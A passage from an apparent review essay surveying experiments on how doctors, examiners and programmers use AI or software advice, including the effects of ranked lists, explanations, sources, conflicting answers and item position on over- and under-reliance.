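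Doctors who judged the list correctly diagnosed the case correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those who misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues infer from this that better judgments about the AI could improve diagnosis. But a doctor who recognises the disease can easily see whether it is on the list, so the correct diagnosis may have led to the correct judgment.

### A trial with emergency patients

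Written cases give doctors all the relevant facts at once, but in a hospital doctors have to gather those facts themselves, often while looking after several patients. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested Isabel under these conditions with 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments. The patients had abdominal pain, fainting, an unexplained fever or vague symptoms such as weakness.

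Each department alternated between periods with Isabel and periods without it. During the Isabel periods, a trainee doctor took each patient's history, examined them, entered the symptoms into Isabel and received a list of possible diagnoses before ordering further tests. The researchers looked for signs of a poor diagnosis over the next 14 days: a changed diagnosis, unplanned medical care, an unexpected move to intensive care in the first 24 hours, or death. At least one of these occurred for 18% of patients in the periods with Isabel and 18% in the periods without it.

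Doctors may have looked at the list without considering more possibilities. With Isabel, they recorded no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of patients, compared with 78% without it, though tests may already have ruled some alternatives out. Trainees also discussed every patient with a senior emergency doctor, who might have caught the errors that a list would otherwise catch. A list also cannot make up for a symptom that the doctor never noticed.

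The trial could have missed a small benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall of five percentage points, a lot to expect when most patients receive a good diagnosis anyway. Their measure was also imprecise, since senior doctors who reviewed a sample of records found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in only 54% of the patients with a warning sign. Diagnoses changed for 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without it, which is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

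### Doctors working with language models

Doctors don't necessarily diagnose better when they can consult an AI that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

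One reason the doctors gained so little from a model that outscored them may be that they had a chatbot rather than a ready-made list. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own questions and may have received worse answers. The doctors may also have seen good answers and rejected them, and the trial can't separate these two explanations.

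McDuff and colleagues had 20 American doctors work on the 302 difficult journal cases described earlier. Each doctor first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses unaided, then revised it using search engines and other standard resources, either alone or together with Google's model AMIE. For every case, one doctor had AMIE and another did not. The researchers suggested that doctors begin by asking AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

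| Who wrote the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors using AMIE were clearly more likely than those using search to include the right diagnosis in their top ten, but only slightly more likely to rank it first. Part of the gain may reflect longer lists, since doctors listed an average of 7.6 diagnoses with AMIE, 6.9 with search and 6.4 unaided.

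Doctors who used AMIE rarely lost a right diagnosis. They added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a ratio of almost seven to one. The ratio was about three to one with search (37 and 12) and two to one in the experiment with ILIAD and QMR. The comparison is loose because the doctors and cases differed, but it suggests that a stronger AI can add right answers without making people drop many they already had.

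The doctors still did worse with AMIE than AMIE did alone, even though they could see images and laboratory tables and AMIE could read only the text. In at least 7% of cases, a doctor's final list lacked a correct diagnosis that AMIE had listed when working alone. In interviews, doctors described discarding suggestions that looked wrong or irrelevant, as a good overseer should, but some of the suggestions they discarded or never obtained must have been right. McDuff and colleagues also observed that doctors tended to stick to their first lists, and suspect that having to write one before seeing AMIE's made this worse.

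A trial published in 2026 produced better results by changing how doctor and AI worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% when clinicians had only traditional resources.

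The synthesis could be as important as the diagnoses. An overseer can use it to see which points of disagreement to examine, but would have to find those points unaided if given only a plain list. No clinicians in the trial received the AI's diagnoses without the synthesis, so the results cannot show how much each part contributed.

### Should the list come before or after the doctor's own view?

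The argument for showing a list early is that doctors think of a few explanations within seconds of meeting a patient, and these guide the rest of the consultation. A list shown at the end may have less influence because the doctor already favours a diagnosis. If doctors have to ask for a list, they must also first realise that they need help. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) cites a trial in which junior doctors treating children sought and read advice from the diagnostic tool Isabel only about 2% of the time.

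Kostopoulou's team compared early and late lists in an experiment with 297 general practitioners in England. Each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for information about symptoms, examinations and tests. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A second group gave a preliminary diagnosis, then saw a list of the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out, and was allowed to change the diagnosis. A third group received no list.

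The doctors were right in 69% of cases with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% without one. Only the early list was clearly better than no list. The evidence that early lists are better than late ones is weaker, because the four-point difference between them could be due to chance. The early list did not make the doctors ask more questions or take longer.

But these doctors had unusually good lists. The early list always contained the right diagnosis, along with an average of 16 others in random order, so the experiment could not show what happens when an early list misleads doctors.

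In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) found an advantage for late use instead. They recruited 190 medical students, trainees and practising doctors in Canada and gave them 16 of the cases from the ILIAD and QMR experiment. The early group used Isabel when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, then read the rest of the case. The late group read the whole case before using Isabel.

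| | Early use of Isabel | Late use of Isabel |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses added after using Isabel | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Diagnoses on the final list | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Final lists with the right diagnosis | 25% | 30% |

Early use produced longer lists, while late use produced more accurate ones. Hautz and colleagues cite this study as support for consulting Isabel early, but the last row of the table supports late use. Timing may not explain that result. The late group could enter symptoms from the complete case, whereas the early group could enter little more than the main complaint, so Isabel probably returned better lists to the late group. An experiment would need to show the same list early and late to isolate the effect of timing.

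People can also defer more to an AI's advice when they see it before forming their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this effect among both the general public and primary care doctors in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The doctors deferred especially strongly when the AI's explanation came first, though wrong advice generally did little to reduce their accuracy. The tool recommended a diagnosis and explained it in plain language, so a ranked list could have a weaker effect.

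These findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. The general practitioners could only benefit from that influence, since the right diagnosis was always on their list. Some of the advice in the skin study was wrong, so greater deference could also mean accepting the AI's errors.

In Harada's trial, the list raised accuracy by 11 points when it contained the right diagnosis and lowered it by 8 when it did not. Suppose that showing the list earlier made both effects 50% larger. If the list always contained the right diagnosis, the gain would rise from 11 points to 17. But when Sakamoto's team checked the system's lists for 381 hospital patients, only 45% contained the right diagnosis. At that rate, the overall gain would rise only from 0.7 points to 1.1, while the loss would grow from 8 points to 12 in cases where the list omitted the right diagnosis,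 which are the cases that most need an overseer.

### When the AI sees the doctor's view first

Putting the doctor first has a drawback too, because a language model that has been shown the doctor's view may repeat it. In Everett's trial, the AI was supposed to reason independently even when the clinician went first. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, but in only 3% when the AI did. Many of these second opinions may therefore have mostly repeated what the clinician had already written. This also complicates the comparison between 85% and 82%, since the order changed the AI's advice as well as when the clinician saw it.

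In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 61 difficult journal cases. They tested eight language models in 21 configurations, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps added. Even when they included the list, they instructed the model to do its own analysis.

On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it, partly because they could copy it, and 5 points less often when the list was misleading and lacked it. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting was essentially unaffected by misleading lists. Telling three of the newer models that the clinician was unsure helped them recover the accuracy they had lost.

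For an overseer, copying is worse than one would think from the average loss of 5 points. If the engineer with the broken server mentions a suspicion about the cache and the AI then puts the cache first, the engineer can't tell whether the AI found evidence for it or repeated the suggestion. Their agreement is informative only if each reached the answer separately. The engineer could write down a first guess without showing it to the AI, have the AI produce its list from the server logs alone, and then compare the two. The doctors in the AMIE study worked in roughly this order and held on to their first ideas too firmly, so the comparison would need to highlight the disagreements, as Everett's synthesis did.

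## What happens when only the format of the advice changes?

Researchers can test whether a list works better than a single answer by giving both to similar people working on the same cases. The closest test so far gave radiologists advice from GPT-4 in different formats. Doctors who read a step-by-step explanation made the most accurate diagnoses, while those who read a ranked list often followed its first item even when it was wrong. But asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers, so part of the difference may come from the quality of the advice. In tests with other people and tasks, participants were less likely to follow wrong answers when they saw sources or contradictions, but conflicting answers also made them less likely to follow right ones.

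### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists who averaged about 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and typed each diagnosis instead of choosing from options. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers left out cases they rated as too easy or too difficult.

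A control group worked without advice. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

- **Single answer:** one diagnosis, with no explanation or a brief one that mostly restated the case. The average length was 63 words.
- **Ranked list:** five diagnoses from most to least likely, each with a short justification but no probability. The list had no residual. The average length was 209 words.
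- **Step-by-step explanation:** one diagnosis and the findings that led to it. The average length was 189 words.

| Advice | Doctors | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Gain in doctors' accuracy over no advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 24 | 15 | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | 30 | 13 in first place, 16 anywhere on the list | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
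| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 16 | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only step-by-step explanations produced a statistically significant gain. Doctors who read them outperformed those given lists by 9.7 points and those given single answers by 7.2, although the second difference was only just significant. All three groups found the advice about equally helpful, so an organisation could not have identified the best format by asking its staff which they preferred.

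### When GPT-4 was wrong

The researchers also counted how often doctors gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. When the advice was a list, they counted only matches with the first item. They judged GPT-4's explanations separately from its diagnoses, because a model can describe a case correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis.

| Advice | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
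|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Doctors shown a list gave GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong more than twice as often as doctors in the other two groups gave its wrong diagnoses. They also departed from its correct diagnoses somewhat more often. On these figures, doctors with the list both over-relied and under-relied on GPT-4 more than doctors with the step-by-step explanation.

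When GPT-4 was wrong, doctors followed about 30% of its diagnoses in both groups, so step-by-step explanations had no clear advantage over single answers. Part of their advantage came from cases where the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty. Doctors accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 81.2% for single answers. GPT-4 was also right in one more case when it reasoned step by step.

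Doctors who rejected a wrong diagnosis often did not find the right one. Those given step-by-step explanations rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. But Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone, which got 16 of the 20 cases right, outperformed every group of doctors, so this group's accuracy must have been below 80%. At least 72.6 percentage points of that accuracy came from the 16 cases GPT-4 got right, which leaves at most 7.4 points for the other four. The doctors therefore found the right diagnosis in fewer than 37% of their answers to those four cases. In roughly a third or more of those answers, they must have rejected GPT-4's error and then made one of their own.

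As with the commission errors in Harada's trial, the table's figures for wrong diagnoses probably include some doctors who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

### Did the format or the advice make the difference?

GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven cases when it wrote a list, in five when it gave a single answer and in four when it reasoned step by step. So the step-by-step version got at least three of the seven cases right that the list version got wrong.

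One case shows how far the advice could differ. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step explanation gave the diagnosis as eye melanoma that had spread. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma", a more general label for cancer that has spread. None of its five items was melanoma, so doctors with the list had to think of that diagnosis themselves.

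A simple calculation suggests that the difference in GPT-4's accuracy could account for the whole gap between the two formats. If doctors used both formats in the same way, they might reach the right diagnosis in 90% of cases when GPT-4's first answer was right and 20% when it was wrong. With step-by-step explanations, which were right 80% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 76%. With lists, whose first item was right 65% of the time, it would be 65.5%. The gap of 10.5 points is slightly more than the experiment's 9.7. The 90% and 20% are illustrative, and the calculation counts the list as wrong in the three cases where the right diagnosis was in second place.

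Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem statistically by controlling for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with lists, and about 1.7 times as high as with single answers. They report similar findings from a model that allowed for differences between doctors and between cases.

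This is the best evidence that the format itself mattered, but the adjustment is crude. It treats all wrong diagnoses alike, although some are much more tempting than others. It may also treat some of the list's errors as correct advice, because the paper by default counts a list as correct if any of its five items is right. If the adjustment used this rule, it attributed the error to the doctors rather than the advice whenever they followed a wrong first item and the right diagnosis was lower on the list.

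The researchers also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The ranking changed:

| Advice | Doctors' accuracy on these cases |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Single answer | 89.6% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 94.0% |
| Ranked list | 95.8% |

Doctors with lists did at least as well here as those with step-by-step explanations. But the percentages and group sizes are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. The comparison therefore suggests that doctors can use a list well when its first item is right, but it provides little evidence about whether they notice when that item is wrong.

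Another check is hard to interpret. The paper reports that, after adjusting for doctors' experience, computer skills and other background, step-by-step explanations beat no advice by 15.1 points but beat lists by only 3.9, which could be chance. If both figures are right, lists beat no advice by 11.2 points, compared with 2.5 before the adjustment. The 3.9 may be mislabelled, since it would fit the earlier results better as the list's gain over no advice. Step-by-step explanations would then have beaten lists by 11.2 points.

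A cleaner experiment would keep GPT-4's first answer to each case the same and vary only what accompanies it, so that every group of doctors would face the same errors. Some doctors would see the answer alone, some would see it with reasons, and others would see it at the top of a list.

### Why doctors might follow the first item

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step explanation lets doctors check the reasoning against what they know. If they find a flaw, they can consider any other diagnosis. A list of five diagnoses may instead narrow their thinking to the named options, and the researchers cite the fault-tree experiments, in which people treated incomplete lists as nearly complete.

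That could explain why doctors failed to look beyond the list, but it doesn't explain why they stayed with the first item. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second. If the list had narrowed doctors' thinking to five options without favouring any of them, more of them should have chosen a diagnosis lower on the list.

The justifications may have held them back. In the case of the woman with eye pain, GPT-4 labelled the first diagnosis "Best Fit" and explained why it matched the findings. It gave a reason to doubt each of the other four, such as that lymphoma in the eye socket would not usually spread so widely. Such a list strengthens the case for the first item. The general-knowledge experiments by Koriat and colleagues suggest that people instead need reasons against the answer they have chosen, since only those clearly improved their calibration.

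The paper's discussion section describes the list as lacking explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, but the methods and the printed example both include short justifications. The experiment therefore tested lists that included reasons supporting their ranking. A list without reasons, or with reasons against the first item, might have a different effect.

The list also gave no probabilities, so doctors could not tell whether GPT-4's first diagnosis was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than its second. The researchers think lists may become more suitable as models become more accurate. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors on these cases, although the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

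### Probabilities for every diagnosis

An earlier experiment on skin lesions gave people a probability for every possible diagnosis. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. The participants sorted close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant or treated as such. They diagnosed each image alone, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered again:

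- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had retrieved;
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

The AI was an image classifier with an accuracy of about 80%. Its seven probabilities raised participants' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The earlier raters' choices also improved accuracy, but the probability of malignancy and the similar images did not. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds to answer with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they looked at fewer of the similar images as the test went on.

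These results suggest that a full list is better than less specific advice. They don't show that a list is better than a single answer, because nobody saw only the AI's most likely diagnosis. The probability of malignancy might help a doctor decide whether to remove a lesion, but participants had to choose a diagnosis, and that probability can't distinguish between two benign ones.

When people changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the AI's first choice. The alternatives seem to have mattered mainly to people who already favoured one of them. Participants who disagreed with the AI typically kept their own diagnosis only if the AI had ranked it second or third. They were also more likely to switch when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. A list with probabilities could therefore help an overseer keep a correct answer that the AI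 rates as plausible, but could also lead them to abandon one that it gives a very low probability.

To test this danger, Tschandl and colleagues gave 155 people some faulty advice. When the AI's first choice was right, they altered the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest. Normal advice had raised these people's accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, while the faulty advice lowered it by a median of 6.3 points. The faulty advice misled people at every level of experience, even though they saw all seven options, including the right one.

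Overall, participants in the main experiment changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 37.5% of the others. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. But the least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they were confident.

The seven diagnoses covered every lesion in the main test, so the list always included the right answer. A list might not include it for a doctor who isn't limited to a fixed set of diagnoses, or for the engineer with the broken server. Other image-labelling tests have used lists that vary in length and sometimes omit the right answer.

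### Reasons that people can check

Step-by-step explanations seemed to help radiologists, but explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing to people who know less about the subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 American adults on difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers prepared using ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Theta was wrong half the time. It gave its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

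| What came with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers looked plausible. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

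People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who open sources may already be more careful, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when they saw no explanation, 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it did not. So explanations made wrong answers more convincing only when they were consistent.

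The researchers found these contradictions in the explanations for three of the twelve questions rather than assigning them at random, and people may have known more about those three. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether one in an otherwise good explanation would lead people to reject a right answer.

These results may differ from the radiologists' because of what people could check. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a mass can look at the scan, but most of Theta's users could not check a fact about the human body or a distant country without opening a source. If so, an explanation helps least when the question is beyond the overseer's knowledge, unless it includes something the overseer can verify. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is a guess.

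Wrong AI advice misleads experts too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on tutoring decisions, presenting the AI's advice as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. In all three formats, people given wrong advice made more wrong decisions than people working without AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and gave only a label, tutors made the wrong decision in 66.0% of cases and the online group in 75.5%.

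*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people catch AI errors while trying to complete a task. It concludes that sources and noticeable contradictions are among the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers, but this conclusion rests largely on Kim's experiment, so the review adds little independent support. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. The review also notes that most studies record only whether people relied on the AI, not whether they doubted the answer or tried to check it. Those studies therefore can't show at which of these steps a format failed.

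### Answers that disagree

Two answers to the same question can also contradict each other. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three passages based on GPT-3.5's output. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others argued for Germany. Afterward, participants answered the original question again, along with others about what they had read.

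The results below cover people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Where three passages did not all contain the same answer, the AI's answer means the one found in two of them. The table leaves out people who saw one passage for each country, because they had no majority to follow.

| What people read | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one |
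|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the AI was consistent, almost everyone followed it, whether it was right or wrong. A dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their own answers, both right and wrong. Disagreement made them more cautious but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The groups were small and the experiment used only one question, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

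Two passages compared more favourably on comprehension. After adjusting for how many of the passages were right, Lee and colleagues found that people who read two conflicting passages understood the material better. Some participants said the conflict had made them stop and think. Among people who read three passages, conflict had no clear effect on comprehension. Many of them seem to have gone with the majority, and the extra reading may also have encouraged skimming. The researchers suggest showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate.

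Each passage gave reasons for its own answer, whereas the radiologists' list gave reasons for its first item. The passages were also unranked, so readers had to decide themselves which answer was more likely.

A majority vote can be reasonable when the advisers are different models with different errors. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make yes-or-no predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether someone would want a second date. Participants predicted once, received advice from one, three or five AIs, and then predicted again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

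Small panels of AIs improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people followed them too readily. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to agree, but wide disagreement confused people and left them less able to judge which advice to follow. An overseer who sees several answers from one model should be more careful about relying on the most common answer, because the same flaw in the model can produce the same error each time.

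*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-item list with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and deception. When the model had low confidence on a question, people recruited online saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

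Most of the improvement came from people accepting the model's right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. If it is real, it accounts for about a third of the total gain, because the model got most of the questions in the experiment wrong. Some of the smaller rise could come from questions where the model's second answer was correct, but no group saw only the first answer, so the experiment can't show whether the second one helped.

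## How does an item's rank affect whether people check it?

An alternative can help an overseer only if they look at it. Researchers have tested how fingerprint examiners, passport officers and programmers use machine-made lists of candidates, which all three had long before language models. Programmers tend to start at the top and often lose patience after about five items. Fingerprint examiners had to judge every item, and they found the right one about as often at the bottom of the list as at the top. When the right item is missing, many people choose a wrong one instead of rejecting the whole list. Researchers have proposed several remedies but tested few.

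### Fingerprints

Police software can compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with millions of stored prints and return a ranked list of the most similar ones. An examiner then decides which, if any, is a match. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the ranking influences that decision. They gave 23 qualified examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality. About half of the lists contained the true match, and its position varied from examiner to examiner. The examiners judged every candidate on every list and believed they were doing ordinary casework.

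| Position of the true match | Share of true matches that examiners missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second of 10, or third of 20 | 28.3% |
| Eighth of 10, or fifteenth of 20 | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The differences in the table could be due to chance. But examiners spent longer on the true match when it was listed first, and they missed more matches when they compared prints quickly, especially matches lower on the list. Dror and Wertheim conclude that a low rank makes some examiners hurry and therefore miss matches. However, examiners chose how long to spend on each print, and they may have moved on quickly from prints that looked wrong. In a later experiment with new prints, position had no clear effect on either time or misses.

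Examiners made only 49 false matches in 55,200 comparisons, most of them in the first two positions. The ranking may not have caused this, because the prints at the top may also have been the most similar. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners chose a wrong print near the top even though the true match was further down. But a close lookalike could fool an examiner wherever the true match is. Also, 37 of the 49 errors came from lists on which an examiner had declared more than one match, so those 37 may have been misclicks.

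The researchers shuffled some of the lists in another experiment, which gives better evidence of bias. False matches were again more common near the top, even after the analysis allowed for shuffling, but there were only 31 false matches.

Later accounts can overstate the effect. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners identified the top print as a match more often, whether or not it matched. The overall figures do not support this for true matches, since examiners identified 73.8% of those in first place and 73.7% of those in last place.

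### Faults in software

Some debugging tools run a program's tests and rank its lines of code by how strongly each is associated with failures. Programmers can skip items on the list or stop reading it, as most overseers of an AI could. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave such a tool to graduate students and asked them to fix two faults, one in Tetris and one in a library for reading XML files.

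In a test of the effect of rank, five students got the original lists and another five got lists on which the faulty lines had moved. In Tetris, the faulty line moved down from 7th place to 35th, and the average time to fix it rose from 10 minutes 12 seconds to 12 minutes 36 seconds. In the XML library, the faulty line moved up from 83rd place to 16th, but the average time also rose, from 15 minutes 12 seconds to 18 minutes 30 seconds. With so few students, both differences could be due to chance.

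Rank may have mattered so little because students could find the fault through other lines and often didn't go through the list in order. Four of the five students whose Tetris fault had moved down the list found it through another line, ranked third, in the same part of the program. In the main experiment of 24 students, more than a third of moves through the list skipped at least one line, and students changed direction about ten times on average. Many searched the list for lines that fitted their own theory of the fault. The only students who mostly went through it in order were those who solved neither task.

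Students often failed to recognise the fault when they reached it. Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the tool then. The other nine continued for another ten minutes on average. A better ranking would not have helped them much, because they had already found the faulty line and needed a way to tell that it was faulty. Many students wanted the tool to explain why each line was on the list.

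Xia, Bao and colleagues found a clearer effect of rank in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (2016). They recruited 36 professional programmers at two Chinese companies and gave each four of 16 real faults from open-source projects. Some received a ten-line list with the fault in the first five places, some received one with the fault in sixth to tenth place, and the rest had no list.

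| Position of the fault | Faults fixed (of 48) | Average time per successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| First to fifth | 47 | 11.4 minutes |
| Sixth to tenth | 45 | 16.4 minutes |
| No list | 37 | 26.5 minutes |

About 75% of the programmers with a list checked the first five lines in order, but only 33% checked the first six in order. Some said they stopped trusting the list if the fault was not near the top. Even so, a fault in the lower half of the list delayed programmers by about five minutes and rarely stopped them from fixing it.

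Xia and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment found no effect because 83rd and 16th place are both too low for programmers to trust the list. If so, moving an answer from eighth place to third could help more than moving it from 80th to 20th. When an AI gives only three to five alternatives, rank may have less effect on whether the overseer reads each one than on how much attention it gets. The radiologists described earlier had only five diagnoses to read, but many still followed the first one when it was wrong.

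The professionals' lists were easier to use than real ones because the fault was always among the ten lines, and the researchers chose the other nine at random from the code that the tests had run. A real tool would choose lines that looked suspicious, and a language model's wrong alternatives usually come with plausible reasons. So an overseer could find it harder to pick out the right item than these programmers did.

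### Faces, and lists without the right answer

Passport offices use face recognition software to catch people who apply under a false name. The software compares an applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and displays the most similar faces, and a member of staff decides whether any of them is the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people make this decision with lists of eight faces, which the software had selected from more than a million Australian passport photographs. The applicant was missing from half of the lists. The researchers displayed the faces in random order, so their experiment did not measure the effect of rank.

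| Who checked the lists | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not on the list" would have been right 50% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained people or the ordinary passport staff were. Those staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, but staff with longer service were no more accurate. The specialists chose the wrong face less often than the others, but when the applicant was on the list, they were just as likely as the others to say that nobody matched.

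People can make poor use of a good list. In a benchmark test with police photographs, the same software put the right person among its first eight candidates about 90% of the time. White and colleagues estimate that the software and its user together would be about half as accurate as the software was in the benchmark. They also think searching such a large database made the task harder, because it produced more convincing lookalikes. A more capable AI might cause a similar problem if it made the wrong alternatives on its lists more convincing as well as the right ones.

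In an experiment, Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 American adults a photograph of a robber and three faces that a search had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber, and participants could answer "none of them", but 74% chose a face. The first face always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. The researchers randomized which face appeared in each position.

Participants rated the first face as most similar to the robber, at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the second and 3.2 for the third. But they chose the three faces almost equally often. Of those who chose someone, 34.5% picked the first, 31.8% the second and 33.6% the third. So position and score together influenced how similar the faces looked but not which one people chose. All three scores were high, however, and a wider gap between them might have had more effect.

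Written information had a stronger effect on people's choices. In a second task with different faces, the researchers randomly gave each face a short note about the person's past. Of the people who chose someone, 51.2% picked the man whose note listed convictions for similar crimes. Words may sway people more than scores do, but the tasks also differed in other ways, including the race of the men shown. If words matter more, the reasons an AI gives for its first answer could influence an overseer more than the answer's position in the list.

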